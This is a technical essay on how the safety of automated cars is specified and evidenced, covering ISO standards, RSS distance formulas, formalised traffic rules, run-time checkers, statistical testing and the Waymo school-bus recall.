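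ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in October 2026 registered the first two parts of its replacement, a full international standard called the ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for every kind of AI, and ISO plans to cover particular methods, such as machine learning, in later parts. Dates in this area tend to slip. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, expected ISO/PAS 8800 by March 2024, nine months before it appeared.

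### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO is also rewriting ISO 26262. A working draft of the vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, whose comment period closed in March 2026, still limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, which covers production and operation, excludes "the nominal performance of E/E systems" from its scope, much as the first edition did in 2011. The drafts therefore keep the scope boundary at which the gantry problem arises.

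The next version of ISO 26262 may treat learned software differently. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), an article from the certification company UL, describes a plan to adapt the software part to machine learning and add guidelines for training data. In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift, among the gaps for the committees to close. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* gives the second quarter of 2028 as the expected publication date. Until then, carmakers have to combine a standard written for hand-coded software with an AI specification that ISO has already begun to replace.

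## Written rules and human-driver standards for driving behaviour

ISO 21448 uses the term "driving policy" for the rules that define which actions a car may take, but it gives engineers little help in writing them. Several groups have tried to write such rules for the car as a whole, covering how closely it may follow, when it may cross a line and how soon it must brake. A tester can check these rules from outside the car, so they apply equally to hand-written software and to an end-to-end network.

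### A formula for following distance

The best-known attempt to write rules for driving behaviour is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They use the term *nominal safety* for the requirement that the car make safe decisions when all its hardware and software work without error, which ISO 26262 does not cover.

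RSS is designed so that a car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a driver surrounded by cars on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into them. The only sure way to avoid such situations is not to drive. RSS has five common-sense rules: the car must not run into the car ahead, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where the view is blocked, and must prevent any accident it can prevent without causing another.

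The first rule becomes a formula. A rear car follows a front car, at speeds *v*_r and *v*_f. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate *b*_f. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, may accelerate at a rate *a* until then, and afterwards brakes at a rate *b*_r. It will stop in time if the gap is larger than

*d* = *v*_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*_r + *aρ*)² / (2*b*_r) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_f),

with *d* set to zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

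Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. Then

*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and *d* to about 24 metres.

The proof that this gap is large enough assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for the whole response time while the front car brakes as hard as the formula allows. Because the front car brakes harder, once the two speeds are equal the gap can only shrink. It is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula covers both moments. Whenever the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to start braking at *b*_r or harder within *ρ* and continue until the gap is safe again or the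 car has stopped.

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this replaces a question about the future with an inequality that software can check from current speeds and positions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for the direction of travel with a theorem-proving program. In the notation used earlier, RSS supplies a proof, rare in this field, that *S*(*x*) lies within *N*(*x*), at least for rear-end collisions and under stated assumptions.

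### How the parameters can be wrong

If the front car brakes harder than *b*_f, the proof no longer applies. A car following exactly 43 metres behind a sports car that brakes at 10 m/s² would need 48 metres in the worst case. It would hit the sports car at about 23 km/h, even though the software had followed its specification and the theorem was correct. The parameters have the same role here as the 1.5 seconds in the emergency braking rule.

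Larger values of *b*_f cover more cars but lengthen the gap. In the extreme case, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 68 metres at 72 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

In the meantime, researchers have had to choose their own values. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses *b*_r = 6 m/s² because the formula then roughly reproduces a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the paper's values give a gap of 48 metres and the rule of thumb gives 50. Hasuo cites another set of values, with faster responses and weaker braking. The two sets give similar gaps at 72 km/h (32 and 34 metres), but at 100 km/h the second requires 61 metres.

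*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a joint project between a safety company and Intel, lists many physical conditions that undermine the proof. Hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, ice, slopes and bends change how hard a car can brake. The rear car cannot detect whether the owner of the car in front has fitted better brakes or tyres. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces each car's braking deceleration by about 1 m/s², which lengthens the 24-metre gap to 28 metres.

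They also found collisions that the original formula misses because its proof assumes that the front car has the better brakes. If the braking rates in the first example are swapped, so that the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the point where the front car stops. But the front car slows first, and the rear car gains about 2.4 metres on it before the speeds match, so the cars collide if the gap was smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues added a further condition for such cases.

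A car designed for the worst case in every respect would keep the following distance needed on an icy hill even on dry, level roads, and few people would want it. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. This is an improvement because the car can drive more cautiously when it is unsure which region it is in, but the guarantee then depends on perception to identify the region correctly. The formula also depends on perception for the gap and both speeds, which it takes as known.

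### Agreeing on what others might do

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, specifies a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may reasonably move, which the safety model of an automated car must take into account. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied its method in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*. They defined traffic scenarios, decided which motions mattered for safety, and took numerical limits for those motions from recorded traffic. Such limits are only as representative as the recordings, so the data problem returns, but it is milder because anyone can read a limit such as a maximum deceleration and object to it.

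According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard does not prescribe how the automated car should behave or how to assess conformity, and it does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together. It also covers only what the automated car may reasonably expect from other road users. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds the reverse question of what other road users may reasonably expect from the automated car. An answer would help, for example, a driver following an automated car that brakes for no visible reason.

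### Traffic law in formal logic

Traffic law already specifies much of what a driver must do, but its authors wrote it for people. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways into *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, each rule has the form

always (premise ⇒ conclusion),

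and exceptions become part of the premise. The ban on passing on the right, for example, does not apply in dense traffic or on acceleration and exit lanes, so the premise excludes these cases.

The translation exposed gaps that human drivers fill without noticing. An overtaking car must be "substantially" faster than the one it passes. German courts have interpreted this as a difference of 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues adopted the same figure for cars because they found no other. The law gives no number for "dense traffic" either, so they chose eight vehicles within 20 metres. They also found a conflict between two rules. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but drivers should merge alternately where a lane ends. The law does not state which rule takes priority.

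They then checked recordings of human drivers at merging points in Germany and China against the formal rules:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance to the car in front | German drivers were too close about 8% of the time, Chinese drivers about 4% |
| Change lanes only with a safe distance to the car behind | Drivers broke the rule in roughly one lane change in four, in both countries |
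| Merge alternately where a lane ends | About 1% of German and over 2% of Chinese vehicles broke the rule |

These rates depend on how the rules are formalised as well as on how people drive. Esterle and colleagues found many more distance violations than an earlier study because they allowed for a reaction time of one second. The recordings also show dense merging traffic, where drivers can hardly avoid leaving small gaps.

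In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024), Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, a group led from Mercedes-Benz, examined four collections of recorded driving that developers use for training. They report that between 0.8% and 6.3% of road users exceeded 50 km/h, depending on the collection. They applied that limit to every road, so some of these people may have been driving legally. Other apparent offences were measurement errors, including cars recorded at almost 100 m/s (360 km/h). They recommend filtering some of the collections before training. A formal rule gives developers a stated reason for removing a clip, even if no car ever uses the rule on the road.

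People disagree about what to conclude from such studies. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) also found that drivers often deviate from speed limits, and it recommends supplementing the rules with knowledge of human behaviour so that automated cars drive more flexibly. This is reasonable for how soon to signal or how briskly to pull away, but much less so for following distance, because copying drivers would mean copying the 8%.

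### Ranking rules that conflict

A car sometimes cannot obey every rule at once. If an obstacle appears too close to stop for, the car may have to cross a double solid line to avoid hitting it. A specification that bans both collisions and line crossings allows no action in that situation.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the automated driving company nuTonomy deal with this by ranking the rules. Each rule in such a *rulebook* is a formula that measures how badly a drive violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. Drive *x* is at least as good as drive *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. In the double-line example, "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross", so the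 car crosses.

A car stopped in the lane ahead gives a harder case. Censi and colleagues compare four paths, here slightly simplified:

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Passes too close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: swing out over the line | No | Yes | No |
| D: swing out further | No | Yes | No |

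The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the preference for short paths lowest. This eliminates A, and D loses to C because it is longer. The choice between B and C depends on how lane keeping ranks against clearance. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the line if clearance does. Censi and colleagues also allow developers to leave two such rules unranked, in which case either path meets the specification.

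In a strict ranking of rules, unlike in a reward function, no amount of lower-ranked benefit can make up for breaking a higher-ranked rule. But if the top rule is "minimise the risk of collision", an automated vehicle will wait indefinitely behind a stopped car when passing it would add even a one-in-a-billion risk. Engineers therefore have to set and justify thresholds below which a risk doesn't count.

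The ranking also makes moral choices visible. In another example, the car can either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming car. Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. Many people would accept this result but reject the principle, since it ranks blame above the amount of harm. Censi and colleagues suggest that, ideally, national regulations based on public debate should set such priorities.

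### Recording what a car should do and why

Engineers with a ranked list still need to know which situations to consider and how to record their decisions. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) try to meet both needs in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. They define a *behaviour specification* as a consistent set of requirements for the manoeuvres a vehicle may perform under specified conditions.

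Their main example is a pedestrian crossing. The obvious requirement, to stop when someone wants to cross, doesn't settle what the car should do if a pedestrian steps into the road a few metres beside the marked area. It can be reasonable to assume an adult there will wait for the car to pass, but a child may believe they still have right of way. Passengers might want the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians expect it to slow down early. Developers have to decide each of these points, and if they don't write the decisions down, nobody can later find out that the car's behaviour depends on an assumption about adults.

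Salem and colleagues therefore record each manoeuvre together with the assumptions behind it and the law or expectation it comes from. They use an *ontology*, a structured description of concepts and their relations that a program can check for contradictions. In their trial with two scenarios under German law, stating the assumptions explicitly helped them find and address gaps. The trial was small, and they ran it themselves. The program can also detect contradictions only in what someone has entered.

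*Behavioural competencies* connect such a specification to the parts of the car. A competency, such as responding to pedestrians, combines an ability, the outcome it should achieve and how well the car must achieve it. Nolte and colleagues see this as a starting point for deriving component requirements from a safety target for the whole vehicle. For illustration, if a car at 30 km/h must stop for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, and braking at 7 m/s² takes 5 metres, perception and planning together must finish within the other 10 metres, or 1.2 seconds. If a learned detector needs eight camera frames to recognise a person, those frames must fit within that time. Nolte and colleagues also recommend analysing hazards at this level before deciding whether a broken sensor, a weak network or a missing requirement might cause them, so the analysis doesn't begin by assuming a malfunction.

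### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have often described a driver whose performance the car must match instead of writing detailed rules. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires the system not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it.

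A test laboratory cannot test against that driver directly, so the regulation includes a simple model of one. In the model, the driver notices the danger once a car cutting in has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Take a car at 60 km/h and another that cuts in at a steady 30 km/h. The gap between them closes as follows:

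| Phase | Duration | Gap closes by |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assesses and reacts | 1.15 s | 9.6 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 4.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 2.4 m |

The model driver therefore needs 16.5 metres. If the gap is 20 metres when the other car begins to drift over, a collision is preventable and the automated car must avoid it, but at 12 metres the collision counts as unpreventable. Testers can repeat this calculation for any combination of speeds and gaps, so they can use the description of a careful driver as a pass/fail criterion.

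The boundary depends on the model's parameters, as it does in RSS. A driver who reacted half a second sooner would need only 12.4 metres. The model is lenient in one respect, because software can often react faster than a person and might prevent collisions that count as unpreventable under the model. It also leaves out anticipation, which is a large part of careful driving. Good drivers often see from a car's position and speed that it is about to change lanes, and they slow down before it does.

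Anticipation matters even more in a city. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers 16 metres before the model driver touches the brake, so the collision would count as unpreventable under the same model. But a careful driver would not have passed the parked vehicles at that speed. A reaction-time model does not account for this mistake because it takes the approach speed as given.

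Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard without a formula. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle must also travel legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This requirement would cover Tesla's rolling stops even if they caused no collisions. The safety standard is based on careful drivers rather than the average driver in the recordings, but no dataset identifies the careful ones. Somebody therefore has to decide how a careful driver would behave, and also choose a number for "acceptably low" risk.

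### The UN rules of 2026

The newest international rules rely less on a single model. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They are a UN Regulation on vehicle approval, numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and a Global Technical Regulation (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

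ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date the rules take effect, but a summary in The Straits Times gives January 2027. The later date fits the usual six months or so before a new UN Regulation enters into force.

The Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). They must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The draft emphasised the safety case and set no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

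This approach can cover hidden pedestrians, which a fixed set of motorway manoeuvres cannot. It also leaves more to assessors' judgement, since it relies on the phrase "unreasonable risk", as ISO 26262 does, and two authorities may read the same safety case differently. Testing vehicles one at a time is also limited because, as *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* points out, there has been no theoretical basis for choosing common test situations so that all the vehicles that pass are also safe together. Two cautious cars from different manufacturers might each pass and still brake in response to each other on a slip road.

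### Checking a learned planner on the road

Approval tests take place before a car goes on sale. A written rule can also run in the car and overrule a learned planner while it drives. Hasuo describes the usual arrangement, known as the *simplex architecture*, which has three parts:

- An **advanced controller** drives most of the time. It can be a neural network that nobody can interpret.
- A **baseline controller** is simple and cautious. With RSS, it carries out the proper response, such as braking at a set rate.
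- A **decision module** checks the rule continuously and switches to the baseline controller when the car is about to break it.

Control returns to the advanced controller once the car meets the rule again. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) requires the car to meet it "robustly", meaning with some margin. The margin also keeps the system from switching back and forth at the boundary.

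This arrangement helps functional safety engineers a great deal because the decision module and the baseline controller are short programs with explicit requirements. Engineers can trace, review and test them as ISO 26262 expects, and the safety proof does not depend on facts about the network. A malfunction of the checker is again a departure from a written specification. However, the guarantee covers only the situations for which somebody has written a rule and proved it, and in all others the network operates unchecked. Hasuo notes that the number of driving scenarios is huge and that even a simple one requires a nontrivial proof.

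Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) built a more flexible checker, *SanDRA*, for cars in which a language model chooses the manoeuvres. It works in five steps:

1. Software describes the traffic situation in words.
2. The language model returns a ranked list of actions, such as "stop and stay in this lane".
3. The software translates each action into temporal logic and adds formalised traffic rules.
4. It calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach in the next few seconds while obeying that formula and avoiding everyone else's predicted positions.
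5. The car takes the first action for which some such states remain at every moment. If no action passes, it follows a fail-safe path prepared for this purpose.

Calculating the reachable states exactly is generally infeasible in the fourth step, so Lin and colleagues use a slightly larger set that is certain to contain all of them. If this set is empty, the action cannot work. A non-empty set is weaker evidence that the action can work, because it might contain only unreachable states added by the approximation, so a planner still has to find an actual path.

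The checker's result also depends on how other road users' movements are predicted. Lin and colleagues tested the checker with the most likely movement of each road user and with the whole set of movements that each might make. Using only the most likely movement misses a driver who does something unusual. Using the whole set protects against that driver but leaves the car less room, so the checker will reject more actions that would have turned out to be safe.

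Some checkers reduce violations without proving compliance. *SafeAuto* (2025) passes a learned model's proposed actions through a network of weighted traffic rules. The share of actions that broke a rule fell by about a quarter on two datasets, from 5.90% to 4.50% on one and from 1.03% to 0.75% on the other. Because the rules are weighted, strong evidence for a forbidden action can still outweigh them. Guan and colleagues list run-time safety assurance among the open challenges for end-to-end driving.

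### False interventions and shared blind spots

A strict checker intervenes when nothing is wrong. Suppose the car that must keep 43 metres at 72 km/h is travelling at that speed when another car merges 20 metres ahead, also at 72 km/h. The gap is not shrinking, and most drivers would drop back a little. A checker that applied only the following-distance rule would brake at 4 m/s² for about a second and slow the car to 58 km/h, perhaps with a lorry behind. This would happen often in busy traffic, because other drivers move into large gaps. Unneeded hard braking is an ASIL D hazard, so the checker can add to that risk while reducing another.

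The same case shows a limit of the proof. The proper response is certain to work only if the gap was safe when the response began, and the merging car took that safe gap away. Under the RSS rules, the merging driver may be to blame for cutting in, but the cars can still crash if that driver then brakes hard.

Engineers can reduce false interventions by assuming stronger brakes, shorter response times or better behaviour from nearby road users. Each change makes the car drive more like a person, but also makes the assumptions more likely to fail. Hasuo mentions a less drastic option, letting the baseline controller swerve as well as brake. The car then needs less distance, but engineers have to prove that the space beside it is free.

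The most serious weakness is in perception. If the checker receives the same list of objects as the planner and a pedestrian is missing from it, neither will detect the error, and the checker's calculation that the road is clear will be correct for the data it received. In Tempe, a checker that relied on the tracks from Uber's perception software would have had no better data than the planner to show that Elaine Herzberg was crossing. False detections also cause problems. If the radar reports a gantry as a stationary vehicle, even a perfectly programmed checker will override a network that had learned to ignore gantries.

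Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, for example one based on cameras and another on radar and laser scanners. Hasuo points to research on comparing the outputs of different sensors and on using a network's confidence scores. Independent sensors help most against faults that affect only one of them, and less in heavy rain, which can degrade all of them at once, or with an object that every subsystem's developers forgot to include.

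## Safety evidence when the specification is incomplete

Run-time checkers protect only against dangers that somebody has written a rule for and that the sensors detect. Engineers have to look for other dangers in how the cars behave. They can count collisions and traffic violations without knowing why a car behaved as it did, so they can collect this evidence even for an end-to-end network that has no specification. However, counting requires a great deal of driving, and somebody still has to decide which events to count.

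### Kilometres without a collision

Suppose that a fleet has collisions at an average rate of *λ* per kilometre, each independent of the others. The probability that it drives *d* kilometres without one is

e^(−*λd*).

Now let *λ* be the highest rate a manufacturer is willing to accept. If the true rate were that high, a long drive without a collision would be a stroke of luck. For 95% confidence, the probability of such luck must be no more than 5%. Solving e^(−*λd*) = 0.05 gives *λd* ≈ 3, so the required distance is

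*d* ≈ 3 / *λ*.

For a limit of one collision per 3.85 million km, this comes to about 11.5 million km without a collision. A hundred test cars each driving 300 km a day would need a little over a year.

A single collision during the test doesn't prove the fleet unsafe, but it raises the required distance to about 18 million km, and a second raises it to 24 million. Many fleets that are safer than required would also fail to complete the original distance without a collision. A fleet with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22% chance of covering 11.5 million km collision-free, and even at a tenth of the permitted rate, about one fleet in four would have a collision within that distance.

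Deaths are so rare that comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles. A manufacturer would need 222 million miles (357 million km) without a death to show that its cars are no worse than that. At the British rate of one per 192 million miles, it would need 576 million.

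Testing is much easier when a driver supervises the car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, gives the example of a lane-keeping function that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct a gentle drift. A manufacturer can demonstrate this rate with 3,000 failure-free hours of driving. Without a driver to correct mistakes, a company that builds the car first and measures its safety afterwards still has years of test driving to do, a situation the paper calls the "Approval Trap".

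### What an update does to the count

The formula depends on three assumptions that rarely hold exactly. One is that collisions are independent, but all the cars in a fleet run the same software. Koopman and Widen mention overloaded phone networks and power cuts that disable traffic lights, either of which can affect hundreds of robotaxis at once. A fleet may drive 11.5 million km without a collision only because no such event occurred.

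The test roads must also resemble the roads the cars will later drive on. For example, miles driven in dry Phoenix are weak evidence of how safely the cars will drive in Detroit snow.

Finally, the software must stay the same. Strictly speaking, the count restarts after every update. Developers can reasonably object that a corrected map label doesn't invalidate a year of driving, but someone then has to argue that the change affected nothing relevant. This argument is hardest to make for a retrained network.

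NHTSA wrote in October 2025 that Waymo's robotaxi fleet was covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, a software version used for eleven weeks would accumulate about 22 million miles (35 million km). That is three times the distance needed to test the limit of one collision per 3.85 million km, but only a tenth of the distance needed to test the limit for deaths.

### Three sensors and a vote

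Engineers can get by with less driving if they know how the system is built. In the BMW paper's example, a car has a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and it brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors missed the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. After a small correction for the limited sample, their estimated failure probabilities are *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss, which has the probability

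*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops in a row to reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole. Knowing the design therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy spray blinds two of them together in one of every 10,000 encounters, the car fails to brake about ten times as often as the formula predicts. A sample of 1,000 encounters has less than a 10% chance of including such a case. The BMW paper assumes independence only for a first estimate and includes a later step for dependent failures.

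Voting between sensors does not affect what the car does with correct information. Three sensors may all correctly detect a school bus stopped ahead, and the car may still drive past it.

### How 99.5% can miss a 98% target

The results of component tests may also be wrong. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) developed a method to account for this uncertainty. In their example, a learned component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests. Its measured *recall*, the share of relevant objects it finds, is 99.5%, and the requirement is 98%. With so many tests, the margin is unlikely to be due to chance. But some labels may be wrong, and the sample may not represent conditions on the road. Adjusting for both lowers the estimated recall to 98.76% and the lower confidence bound to below 98%, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that the component meets the requirement.

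Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain the arithmetic behind such adjustments. They divide an opinion about the component into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. After *r* passes and *s* failures,

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

If engineers trust the measurement only to a degree *t*, they multiply *b* and *d* by *t* and add the amount removed to *u*. The best estimate of recall is then *b* + *u*/2. For 39,800 passes and 200 failures, a trust of *t* = 0.985 gives an estimate of about 98.76%. The uncertainty rises from 0.00005 to 0.015, the same as after about 130 fully trusted tests. A doubt of 1.5% about the labels and the sample therefore cancels nearly all the benefit of 40,000 tests, and a million more tests of the same kind would hardly help.

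The adjusted figure accounts for doubt but is not a better measurement. The formula treats whatever engineers distrust as a 50/50 chance, although wrong labels can also make a component look worse than it is. Someone must also choose *t*. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies must establish how well the calculated bounds match real statistical uncertainty.

Herd and Burton tried the method on a network that recognises traffic signs, because a car that misses a construction sign may fail to hand control back to its driver. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Allowing for the small sample reduced the defensible value to 95.6%, and also allowing for how well the network's confidence scores match its actual success rate reduced it to 94%. They then considered how much of the operational design domain the images covered, measured by combinations of conditions such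 as fog, rain, time of day and state of the road. The lower bound was 91% if the images covered 99% of these combinations, and 70% if they covered 90%.

Engineers need a list of conditions to calculate coverage, and that list is part of a specification. The underlying definition of success is also part of a specification. Herd and Burton write it like a partial specification, with assumptions about the input and guarantees *G* that the output must meet when those assumptions hold. Since no model does this perfectly, they weight each input by how often it occurs and require the share of successes to reach a set level. Engineers still have to write *G* themselves before they can use statistics to estimate how often it holds.

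### Crash records of driverless fleets

On the road, the simplest choice for *G* is "no collision", and Waymo has by far the most data. According to NHTSA, its cars passed 100 million miles (161 million km) in July 2025. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though this figure is less certain because such crashes are rare.

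Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Koopman and Widen explain why the choice of baseline matters so much. The average human driver has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow, at dusk or drunk. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile differ by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road. A robotaxi company could therefore report a reduction of as much as about 80% merely by driving on safer roads than its baseline. Kusano and colleagues avoided much of this problem by matching the cities, and the comparison with recent car models accounts for the age of the cars.

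Another objection is that Waymo employees took part in both studies. Liability claims also count mainly the crashes for which an insurer has to pay, whereas Koopman and Widen want companies to include crashes that were legally someone else's fault. They imagine robotaxis that brake for no visible reason and are hit from behind twice as often as human drivers, without ever being to blame. Kusano and colleagues, however, counted crashes regardless of fault.

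Koopman and Widen also warn of a *risk subsidy*. A car with automatic emergency braking may have a better safety record than older cars even if its automated driving makes it less safe than the same car driven by a person. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one driver assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, although their cars were still much safer than the average American vehicle.

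These objections cannot account for such large and consistent reductions, so Waymo's cars very probably caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same streets. The two studies cannot establish the same for deaths, and both combine data from many versions of the software. Koopman and Widen point out that one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it, and an average over past versions does not rule this out.

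### Waymo and the stopped school buses

An August 2025 update to Waymo's cars introduced a dangerous behaviour, although it caused no crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on while the signals were still active.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no known problems of this kind before the August release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

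Staying put for a school bus and making way for one are both sensible requirements, but the software prioritized the wrong one when they conflicted. Ranked rulebooks are meant to solve this kind of problem. The case also shows how an update can undermine old evidence. Waymo had introduced the make-way features before August, but once another part of the software changed, millions of earlier miles no longer showed that the features were safe.

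Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report. Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The correction prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over making way. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

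NHTSA noted in an email to Waymo that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November. At least five came after the update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and said that the company refused. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district's count had reached 20 by early January.

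One of the later cases, in Austin on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a multi-lane road. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

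The car had recognised that there might be a school bus with active signals, but the design relied on a single answer, which was wrong. Changing which of two driving rules took priority could not have prevented this. Cruise's software had a similar weakness, because a single misclassification was enough to make a car move with a person underneath it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess the remedy and determine what caused the later incidents. Besides the Austin cases, public schools in Atlanta recorded six violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency saying that "a majority" of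 the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, and notes that the query is not a finding. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citations since March.

Neither statement settles whether the correction worked. The faulty release was widely in use for only about two months before the correction, and up to a year has passed since, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they became much rarer. Waymo's figure suggests that incidents did become much rarer. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, and at that pace another 20 weeks of school would have brought about 34 more. But a citation requires a police officer or a camera, so some violations may have gone uncited.

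The useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo could then apply the zero-failure rule to encounters instead of kilometres. To show a rate below one violation in 10,000 encounters, for example, its cars would need 30,000 encounters without a violation.

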